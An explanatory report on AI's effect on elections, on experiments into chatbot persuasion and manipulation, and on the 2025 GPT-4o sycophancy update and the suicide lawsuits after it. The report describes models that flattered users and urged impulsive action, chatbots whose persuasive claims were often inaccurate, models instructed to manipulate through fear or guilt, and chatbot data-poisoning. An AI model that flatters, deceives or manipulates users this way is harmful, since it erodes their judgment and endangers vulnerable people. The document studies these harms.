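Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed 78 cases of AI use in the 2024 elections for *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The magazine WIRED had collected the cases, and they found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. In one of these, a California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used an AI copy of it to talk to voters. For each of the other 39, they estimated that making a similar fake without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor, would have cost no more than a few hundred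 dollars.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that 78 cases worldwide is surprisingly few and that the database may have large gaps. Their cost comparison also works best for single fakes. Making ten thousand different fakes without AI, at $300 each, would cost $3 million, while a model could produce them for very little. They respond that getting voters to look at fakes was always harder than producing them.

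Meta's figure is the most quoted and the hardest to interpret. Clegg (2024) wrote in *What We Saw on Our Platforms During 2024's Global Elections* that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of all fact-checked misinformation during the main elections, including those in the US, India and the EU. Fact-checkers examine only some posts and can count a fake as AI only if they recognise it as such. Meta also seems to have divided political AI content by misinformation on every subject, which would make the share look smaller.

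Meta had a clearer view of covert networks because it finds them by how their accounts behave and doesn't need to recognise AI content. It took down about 20 new influence operations in 2024 and found that AI had given such networks only "incremental" gains in productivity. But several operations had moved much of their activity to platforms with fewer safeguards. For example, fake videos about the US election appeared on X and Telegram, and American intelligence agencies linked them to Russia.

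### Voters who asked a chatbot

Chatbots can also misinform voters unintentionally, by giving wrong answers to honest questions. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025) studied this for AISI in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, surveying 2,499 UK adults in the four days after the July 2024 general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had used one to research politics and current affairs before the vote, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. On a separate question about sources of political information, 9% of respondents named chatbots and 54% named television.

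The researchers then ran randomised trials with 2,858 people. In the first, participants rated how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19. They researched two of these subjects, using either a chatbot or a search engine, and rated the statements again. Both groups came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less, by almost the same amount. In the second trial, some participants used GPT-4o after the researchers had told it to argue for one side or to agree with the user. These instructions made no detectable difference to what participants believed.

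The first trial was not precise enough to show that chatbots and search engines are equally helpful. Researching a subject widened the gap between belief in true and false statements by 0.26 on the researchers' scale. The estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13, so chatbots could have been anywhere from about a third less helpful than search to 50% more helpful. Luettgau and colleagues had decided in advance which differences were too small to matter, and they report that the interval extends beyond that range.

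The trials are still good evidence against the idea that chatbots lead voters to believe many falsehoods. But they covered short sessions with mainstream models that could not search the web, so they provide little evidence about a chatbot built to promote one party. Other experiments have found that chatbots can shift political opinions, and AISI describes chatbots' effect on belief in misinformation as an open question.

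### Why the effect was small

Kapoor and Narayanan's main explanation is that demand limits misinformation more than supply does. People look for stories that fit what they already believe, and the internet had more false stories than anyone could read long before AI. Someone who is sure a candidate is senile will share a clumsy clip that seems to prove it, while the candidate's supporters will dismiss even a perfect fake. More fakes therefore mostly compete for the same partisans' attention. Kapoor and Narayanan think this applies best to polarised countries where the main parties can reach voters about equally well. A fake might face less competition where there is little reliable news.

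Partisans also had plenty of fakes that needed no AI. Someone slowed down a recording of Harris to make her sound drunk or ill, and someone in India cut the word "not" out of a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi so that he seemed to predict his own defeat. The News Literacy Project, a US charity, found that such "cheap fakes" were seven times as common as AI-generated content in the misinformation it documented about the US election. In Bangladesh they were over 20 times as common as deepfakes. Two of the biggest falsehoods in the last weeks of the US campaign, about immigrants eating pets and about hurricane relief, did not depend on AI either, as Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact.

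Even when a message reaches voters, it rarely changes their choice. *Don't Panic (Yet)* cites an analysis of 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in the United States, which found an average effect of zero on the choice of candidate in general elections. In another experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters were shown an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with only small effects on turnout. Parties and their allies spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 US elections, so someone posting AI-generated images online was unlikely to be much more persuasive. This evidence concerns ordinary advertising, though, and a convincing fake recording of a candidate taking a bribe might change more votes.

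*Generative Propaganda* (2025) gives a rival explanation. Influencers, political consultants and other creators tended to make their use of AI obvious or use it to promote their own side, because deception could bring legal trouble and damage their reputations. If that is the main reason, the calm of 2024 was more fragile than the other explanations suggest. Voters will probably remain hard to persuade, but parties can stop fearing embarrassment as soon as their rivals use AI deceptively without consequences.

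### What the studies could not see

CETaS worked largely from public sources, and fact-checkers work from posts that someone has noticed. Neither would pick up a voice message that circulated only in private family chats, or a fake so good that nobody questioned it. The counts therefore overrepresent fakes that failed to fool people. Stockwell (2025), in *Lessons Learned*, asked for better access to platforms' data for this reason.

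Small effects on votes are also very hard to detect. Suppose a million people vote and one candidate wins by 5,000 votes. A fake that persuaded 3,000 of the winner's supporters to switch sides would reverse the result by changing only 0.3% of votes. A survey of 2,500 people has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so it could not detect the change. Finding no effect therefore doesn't rule out an effect of this size. It does make a large effect unlikely, because a swing of several points caused by a deepfake would probably have shown up in polls or in surprising results.

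Some harms don't affect the election result. During the UK campaign, people accused a real candidate of being an AI invention because his profile picture looked edited, and he received abuse. In the US, some people claimed Biden's televised address about leaving the race was fake. Neither rumour involved a deepfake, but both were easier to believe because people knew deepfakes existed. CETaS also found deepfake pornography of female politicians in the UK, which could discourage women from standing for office.

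Local elections were probably a better place than national ones to look for the largest effects on votes. Local voters know less about the candidates and may be more open to persuasion, and fewer journalists and fact-checkers are watching. CETaS found that AI fakes in the US had targeted candidates down to the local level, but none of the main studies measured their effects there.

A count of fakes from 2024 can't settle whether AI will change future elections. Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that better tools would not make much difference, and pointed to earlier warnings that had come to nothing, including those about OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and Meta's LLaMA in 2023. Those failed warnings are a fair reason to distrust the next one, but all of those tools were much weaker than the models of 2026.

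### The elections of 2025 and 2026

More than 100 national elections were due in 2025. *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) found that people were using AI to run financial scams, try to keep voters at home and make fakes that were harder to debunk. Some political parties were making the problem worse, as were data-poisoning attacks, which plant false material where chatbots will pick it up. These findings show changes in how people misused AI, but they don't show that anyone won or lost an election because of it.

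By October 2026, ahead of the US midterms in November, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated adverts worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) adds that the project considers its figure almost certainly too low, because AI is hard to detect. *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (Walker, 2026) reports that most of the adverts came from Republican campaigns and put their opponents in invented scenes. One showed a Democratic Senate candidate laughing at cards that read "Death to America" and "Celebrate 9/11".

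Many viewers would have recognised a scene like that as an attack, which fits the idea that creators prefer obvious fakes. But much of this content was not labelled as AI-generated. The adverts also came from established campaigns that could pay for advertising, so they had little difficulty reaching voters.

Chatbot safeguards still had gaps before the 2026 US midterms. The Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that they consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but that most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own. In other tests before the vote, several chatbots produced realistic photos of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox, according to Political Wire's *The Many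 Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026). AI companies set up election "war rooms", Newton (2026) reported on election day in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms*.

In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped an Iranian influence operation. The operators used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles, and tried to place almost 100 of these in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. Ahmed quotes Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, as saying that the articles seemed authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish.

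This operation partly undermines a reassuring argument about 2024 from *Don't Panic (Yet)*, that AI can improve a fake but can hardly make its source more trustworthy. The Iranian operators persuaded real publications to print their work, so readers saw it under a name they might already trust. But the operation amounted to only about 100 articles, and OpenAI caught it.

### Does the 2024 conclusion still hold?

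Several groups using different methods looked for a large effect of AI disinformation on national results in the 2024 elections and did not find one. Nothing since has overturned that finding.

One of the main reasons to expect AI disinformation to have little effect no longer holds for 2026. CETaS had attributed the small effect partly to low volume, but spending on AI adverts has since risen more than 2,700-fold. Research on persuasion still suggests that most of this spending changed few votes, because voters are as hard to persuade with AI-generated adverts as with any others, but this is an inference from older adverts. The figures published around the midterms cover what campaigns made and spent, and don't measure the effect on votes.

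The 2024 evidence is weakest on chatbots, because voters now rely on them more. In a survey by the American Association of Political Consultants Foundation, one in five US voters planned to use AI to research a race on their ballot, and about two in five had already received election information from an AI search summary. Groups on the left and the right now study what chatbots tell people about candidates, and at least one offers advice on how to change it. AISI's trials tested chatbots that nobody was trying to influence in this way. A new trial could choose a local race where voters have few other sources to check, and compare today's chatbots before and after someone plants slanted material for them to find.

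## How persuasive are AI systems in controlled experiments?

Experiments can detect effects that election studies miss, because they compare people who talk to a persuasive chatbot with similar people who don't. In recent experiments, a conversation of about ten minutes moved opinions on policy by around 10 points on a 100-point scale. But the researchers paid people to have that conversation, and most of the change faded within months.

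### The usual design

Participants first rate their agreement with a statement, such as a proposed policy, from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly gives each of them either a chatbot with instructions to change their mind or a control task, often a chat about something neutral. Everyone rates the statement again. The effect is

*effect* = *mean final rating after persuasion* − *mean final rating in the control group*

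usually with an adjustment for the first ratings. If both groups start at 45 and finish at 58 and 47, the effect is 11 percentage points, not 13, because the control group rose by two points without any persuasion. An 11-point effect doesn't mean that 11% of people changed sides. Everyone may have moved by 11 points, or a fifth of them by 55.

### Model size, training and facts

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest investigation of this kind, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, which consisted of three experiments in the UK. They tested 19 models on 707 political issues, in more than 91,000 conversations averaging nine minutes. The preprint reports 76,977 participants. The version published in *Science* in December 2025 reports 42,357, probably because some people took part more than once.

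The researchers varied the models' size, training and instructions. The table shows how many points each change added to the effect.

| Change | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times the computing power in the first stage of training | 1.6 |
| 100 times the computing power (a projection) | 3.2 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, believed to be the same size | 3.5 |
| A reward model chooses the replies of open-weight models | 2.3 |
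| A reward model chooses the replies of commercial models | 0.6 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | 2.3 |
| Information about the user | 0.4 |

The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o differed only in post-training, the later stages of training in which a developer shapes how a model answers. OpenAI's changes increased persuasiveness by more than the researchers would expect from 100 times the computing power. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, size had no reliable effect on persuasiveness. The newer GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, although both are probably much larger.

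Hackenburg and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies each time, and this reward model picked one. Training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations had almost no effect on how persuasive they were.

The more persuasive models and prompts tended to produce more factual claims. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 more points of persuasion. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Some methods that work for human campaigners, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than telling the model to be persuasive.

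These extra claims were less accurate. Across the whole study, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professionals. For the newer GPT-4o, the share fell from 78% to 62% when the researchers told it to use facts. But false claims don't seem to be inherently more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* quotes one of the researchers, David Rand, as saying "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth". Accuracy may fall because a model that has to find 25 claims in nine minutes runs out of good ones.

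Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a system combining the best methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. They also estimated that almost 30% of the system's claims would be inaccurate.

One study found conversations with a model 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. But in a smaller American study, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found that neither interactive nor personalised messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. The two studies' results on personalisation are fairly consistent, with little added effect in either.

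### Why a slowdown in model size might not slow persuasion

The first stage of training gives a model its knowledge and fluency. Arguing for a change to parking rules takes perhaps a dozen relevant facts, which a fairly small model can supply. Post-training largely determines whether the model uses those facts or gives a short, balanced answer. This would explain why the reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

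AI systems could therefore continue to become more persuasive even if developers stopped building larger models. A group that cannot afford a data centre could still post-train a small model if it had records of which conversations changed people's minds. At nine minutes each, the 56,283 training conversations come to about 8,400 hours, which is expensive for a university but not for a government or a large company. Models could also get larger without getting more persuasive if developers trained them to give shorter and more balanced answers.

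A reward model can learn to predict people's reactions and then score any number of replies, so persuasion may not have to improve slowly even though no program can mark it right or wrong. But reward models added only 0.6 points to the persuasiveness of commercial models, so there is no sign yet of the rapid growth seen in hacking.

### Presidential candidates

People's opinions of well-known politicians are harder to change. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, describe a *Nature* study by Lin and colleagues. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Support for the model's candidate rose by about 2 to 3 points out of 100. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after talking to a pro-Harris model, according to Bailey and Torres (2025), in *AI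 Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*.

In Massachusetts, the same researchers had models argue about a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, and the effect was more than 10 points. People had probably thought much less about psychedelics than about Trump, and the same is true of most local candidates.

Vargiu and Nai compare the shift in candidate support with the effect of political advertising, which moves vote choice by less than one point. The comparison is loose, because someone who moves from 20 to 23 on a scale of support for Harris would still vote for Trump. Participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Models arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in every country studied, including Canada and Poland, although the researchers had told all the models to stick to facts.

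### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, matched participants with either an AI model or a human persuader, without telling them which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a £1,000 prize. The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and ordinary members of the public by 8.2. These results put the models above the "medium" level of persuasion that OpenAI defined in 2023, at least in text.

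The models' advantage apparently came from their speed. A debater's typical reply had 54 words and took 95 seconds, while a model produced 294 words almost at once. Models limited to the debaters' length and pace only tied with debaters who had practised against the AI. People can say far more than 54 words in 95 seconds, so a canvasser talking to someone face to face might do better than these results imply.

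Participants were poor at noticing errors. Those who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied.

The models also raised more money than human canvassers. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21 pence more than a control group, and those who talked to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years gave 7 pence more.

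Getting people to act seems to require different methods from changing their minds. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask people to sign real petitions. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. Telling the models to give facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the least effective of eight for getting signatures. The models changed opponents' opinions more than supporters', but they got signatures mostly from people who already agreed. Experiments that measure only opinions could therefore miss a more practical use of AI in campaigns, which is getting a party's own supporters to act.

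### Manipulation by subject and country

Most of these experiments counted any change of mind, whether or not the model argued honestly. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the nine Google DeepMind studies in the UK, the US and India, which also tracked manipulative tactics.

Participants discussed a public policy, two invented investment funds or two invented food supplements with Gemini 3 Pro. Some talked to a model instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Others talked to one that had a hidden goal but was told not to deceive. A control group read cards that also favoured one side.

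The model was most effective in finance, where it changed opinions more than the cards did and led more people to invest a bonus. On public policy, it changed opinions and won more petition signatures, but not significantly more donations. It was least effective in health, where it reversed more people's opinions than the cards did only when instructed to manipulate. Without those instructions, it was worse than the cards at strengthening an existing preference. The health cards may explain part of this gap, since they looked like reviews from a focus group and were unusually persuasive.

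Results from India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. On health and policy, Indian participants were less likely to strengthen their opinions but more likely to commit themselves, for example by spending their bonus. Americans were more likely than Britons to strengthen their views on policy and to donate. The *Science* experiments used only UK adults, so their results may not apply well to other countries.

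The model used manipulative tactics in 30.3% of its replies on public policy when instructed to, and in 8.8% otherwise. Yet the two versions usually had similar effects on people. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of opinion, while vilifying other groups was associated with more. Training a model to stop using these tactics would make it more honest, but perhaps not much less persuasive.

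### From a paid survey to a campaign

A chatbot can persuade only people who talk to it. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tried to recruit people through advertisements on Meta. Of the 8,253 people who saw one advertisement offering $1 for a conversation, 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. At that rate, showing it to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and persuade about 57,000 people.

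That last figure comes from the researchers' survey experiments, in which a conversation raised the share of people who supported a policy by about 13 percentage points at first and 5 points about a month later. They calculated

*cost per persuaded person* = *cost per conversation* / *share of people persuaded*

Without the $1 payment, advertising and computing cost $3.68 per conversation, or $74 per persuaded person ($3.68 / 0.05). Recruiting through a survey site lowered the cost per persuaded person to $48. The paper's estimate for ordinary video advertisements was $100. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports almost the same figures from the paper's later journal version.

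The comparison is generous to chatbots. Chen and colleagues assumed that an advertisement keeps only 1% of its experimental effect in real life, the lowest estimate from the 12 experts they asked, while a chatbot keeps all of its own. The median estimate was 14%, which would cut the cost of advertising to about $7. People who choose to talk to a chatbot are probably more attentive than people waiting for a video to start, but the chatbot is cheaper only if advertising keeps very little of its effect in real life. The researchers used older models, however, and better ones could lower the chatbot's cost.

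The effect also fades over time. In the *Science* study, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the study with debaters again after five to ten months, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect or the effect on donations. This fading matters less to a campaign that reaches people just before they vote. Using the immediate 13-point effect instead of the later 5 points lowers the $74 figure to $28.

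Participants in these experiments also heard from only one side. In a real campaign, opponents respond, and they may attack the chatbot as well as its arguments. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to correct people's misconceptions about economics. People found it less persuasive if they thought it was politically biased. Knowing that a chatbot is an AI seems to matter less, since Chen's chatbot was equally persuasive whether it said it was a person or an AI.

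According to Hackenburg and colleagues, campaigns and covert influence operations were reportedly using AI to hold text conversations with voters by 2026. Such reports show that the method is used outside experiments, but they don't measure how many votes it changes.

### Natural limits and everyday assistants

According to some theories of communication, there are hard psychological limits on how far any message can move people. The experiments give this view some support. The models' lead over human persuaders was smaller among people who already leaned towards the model's side, views of presidential candidates barely changed, and most effects faded. Better chatbots also don't increase the limited attention people have for politics.

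Some of these limits wouldn't apply to an assistant that people already use every day. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots each week, so the assistant's developer wouldn't need to recruit anyone. Chen and colleagues expect users to find chatbots more persuasive as they come to trust them and feel attached to them. The small benefit from personalisation is weak evidence against this, because the models in the *Science* study had only a participant's first rating, a short explanation of it and at most nine personal details. An assistant might have a year of someone's questions about money, health and family.

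Repetition could matter even more. Suppose each conversation moves someone by 10 points and 40% of any shift survives each month (both numbers are invented). The total shift would level off at about 17 points (10 / 0.6) with one conversation a month and about 52 with one a week. The weekly figure is hard to believe, because the fifth conversation would mostly repeat the first four. The real figure depends on how quickly people stop responding to repeated conversations, which Hackenburg and colleagues list as a question for future research.

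An assistant may not be able to push so hard, because most people use one for their own purposes and would notice if it kept returning to immigration. In AISI's trials after the 2024 UK election, telling GPT-4o to argue for one side also made no detectable difference to which statements users believed. A developer that wanted to influence its users would probably do better by slightly slanting the assistant's answers to their own questions. A slant that moved opinions by half a point would be hard to detect in an experiment like the one with debaters, where the margins of error were about 1.5 points, but it could reach every user at almost no extra cost.

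## Do the chatbot harms of 2025 show that social influence was underweighted?

A chatbot can harm people by agreeing with them as well as by changing their minds. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion and also released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so much that the company withdrew it within days. Later that year, several families sued OpenAI over deaths they linked to ChatGPT. These events are the main evidence for the view that AI safety work had shifted too far from social harms towards hacking and weapons.

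### The update that flattered its users

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. According to the company's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, as well as flattering them. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

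The fault came from training. OpenAI scores a model's answers with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update it added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes that this signal and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

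An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A user plans to spend their savings on a doubtful business. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval counts for 10% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 0.76 to 0.54. If approval counts for half, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.60, and training makes flattery more likely. Giving approval too much weight can therefore produce a flattering model even if nobody wants one.

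Before release, OpenAI's automatic tests of the update's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had people studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The company relied on the favourable results over the testers' unease and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

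Users' approval was poor evidence because people tend to like sycophantic advice even when it serves them badly. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants got advice about a conflict with another person from either a sycophantic model or a more balanced one. Those with the sycophantic model became less willing to repair the conflict, but they trusted the model more, rated its answers more highly and were more likely to say they would use it again. The sycophantic answers also mentioned the other person less often, which may be why participants were less willing to make up. The experiments show that a company could make its advice worse while its approval ratings rise, though they measured only what people intended to do, not whether any friendships ended.

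### The lawsuits

The best-known early case concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had sexualised conversations with a *Game of Thrones* chatbot on Character.AI before he died by suicide. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI and Google in October 2024. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed in principle to settle this case and several others in January 2026, without admitting liability in the filings. The court then dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). A settlement doesn't establish what caused a death, because companies also settle to avoid the cost and publicity of a trial.

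Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious his conversations had become, but that ChatGPT kept talking because OpenAI had put engagement ahead of safety (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It says that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had told it of suicidal thoughts going back years (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide*, 2025). Both accounts could be partly right, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still make matters worse in its other replies. OpenAI has acknowledged such breakdowns and promised, in *Helping people when they need it most*, to make its safeguards more reliable in long conversations.

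Seven more suits followed in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026 a San Francisco court put twelve cases under one judge (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By 1 December there were 33 (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026). One of the newest is from Charbel Habib, whose 15-year-old son Mathias died in April 2026. Habib alleges that ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor, romanticised death and did not end the conversation when Mathias spoke of suicide.

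A central legal question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. If it is a product, the families can use strict liability, which requires them to prove that the design was defective but not that OpenAI was careless. OpenAI argues that it is a service. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) expects causation to be decisive for the negligence and wrongful death claims. In April 2026, a judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate federal suit about a man who killed his mother and then himself (*OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, Daily Journal, 2026). That ruling was about overlap with the state cases. None of these settlements and rulings decides whether a chatbot caused anyone's death.

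State governments have also sued OpenAI, starting with Florida in June 2026 and followed by eight more states on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents. That may be easier to prove than a wrongful death, because a state can compare what OpenAI told the public with what the company knew. The states also cite sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulates users to keep them engaged.

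### How many people are affected?

Lawsuits describe individual cases, and OpenAI is the main source for numbers. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many users show signs of three problems in a given week. The numbers of people in the table are based on an assumed 800 million weekly users, the figure in TechBriefly's *OpenAI reveals over 1 million users discuss suicide with ChatGPT weekly* (2025).

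| Sign in a user's messages | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once. OpenAI also warns that its detection system produces false alarms, which matter a great deal at rates this low. If the system wrongly flagged one user in every 1,000, those errors would make up two thirds of the 0.15%. The system must also miss people, so the true numbers could be higher or lower.

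Ordinary emotional use is far more common. In AISI's UK survey, 8% of people used AI for emotional purposes at least weekly. Nolan cites a survey by the nonprofit Common Sense Media in which 72% of American teenagers had tried AI companions. These figures are much larger than OpenAI's because they include people who vent to a chatbot about a bad day, many of whom say it helps.

### Why a rate doesn't show causation

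People in distress look for someone to talk to, and a chatbot is free and available at any hour. Suppose 1% of users have suicidal thoughts in a given week regardless of what software they use, and 15% of those mention it to ChatGPT. OpenAI would then record that 0.15% of users raised the subject that week, even though ChatGPT had caused none of their suicidal thoughts. The rate would be the same if ChatGPT talked half of these people out of their plans or made half of them worse, because OpenAI counts who raises the subject, not what happens to them afterwards.

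A rising rate would be just as hard to interpret, because it could mean either that chatbots were making people ill or that more people trusted chatbots enough to mention their illness.

Comparing heavy users with light users doesn't solve the problem either. In 2025 the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran a randomised trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the kind of conversation, but participants chose how long to use it. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end. Heavy use may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have used it more. Only the comparisons between assigned groups can tell these explanations apart.

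The sycophancy experiments assigned people to the models at random, so they are good evidence of cause and effect, but for a mild outcome. The evidence for the worst outcomes consists of individual cases. More than a million people a week apparently discuss suicide with ChatGPT, and some of them would die even if it always responded perfectly. A transcript of a bad response is reason enough to fix the chatbot, but it can seldom show that the person would otherwise have lived.

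### What companies and governments did

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release and treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block one. In October 2025 it updated GPT-5, by then ChatGPT's default model, with help from more than 170 clinicians. In difficult conversations, they found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI also added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models.

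Automated tests of difficult conversations gave these results for GPT-5 before and after the update:

| Subject | Acceptable answers before | Acceptable answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27% | 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% |

Before the update, the model did best on suicide and self-harm, the only one of these subjects already in OpenAI's standard safety tests. It did much worse on the other two, but improved greatly within about ten weeks once OpenAI worked on them. This suggests that the poor results came more from neglect than from difficulty. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the company built the tests around cases its models were getting wrong, and one set may be harder than another. The tests also measure whether answers meet OpenAI's own standard. Clinicians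 agreed with one another on whether an answer was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, and nobody measured whether users were better off.

Character.AI announced in October 2025 that it would ban users under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters. The families' lawyers worried about how young people who depended on the chatbots would cope with suddenly losing them. AISI's study of outages gives this worry some support, because some users reported losing sleep and neglecting their responsibilities.

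Regulators began to act at about the same time. In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character.AI and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers, without accusing them of wrongdoing. California then passed a law on companion chatbots, SB 243, which took effect in January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. They must also give users they know are minors regular reminders to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law targets specific product features and doesn't require anyone to measure whether a chatbot leaves its users better or worse off.

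### The case that priorities overcorrected

Critics of the new priorities can point out that the April update caused trouble without an attacker or a breakthrough in ability. According to OpenAI's post-mortem, the safety tests that could block a release at the time mostly covered harm by malicious users, and the checks on the most advanced models covered risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. A model could pass all of these and still encourage a user in a manic episode to stop sleeping.

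Nobody with the power to stop a release was also responsible for emotional harm. OpenAI admitted that its reviews of general behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than those for its tracked risks. Google's and Anthropic's frameworks set no threshold for emotional harm, and the US testing centre has no mandate to study it. On this view, developers tested much less carefully for harm from everyday use than for the disasters they could imagine.

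The critics' third argument is that a small risk to each user can add up to many deaths. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 million people a year discuss suicide with a chatbot and that careless replies raise each person's risk of dying by 1 in 5,000. That would cause 2,000 extra deaths a year, which is on the scale of OpenAI's 2025 definition of severe harm, though the deaths would not happen in a single event.

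By the same calculation, if careful replies *lower* the risk by 1 in 5,000, they save 2,000 lives a year. The critics therefore don't need to prove that chatbots do more harm than good, because priorities depend on the difference between a well-tested version and a poorly tested one. That difference could be large even if both versions help people on balance.

### Replies

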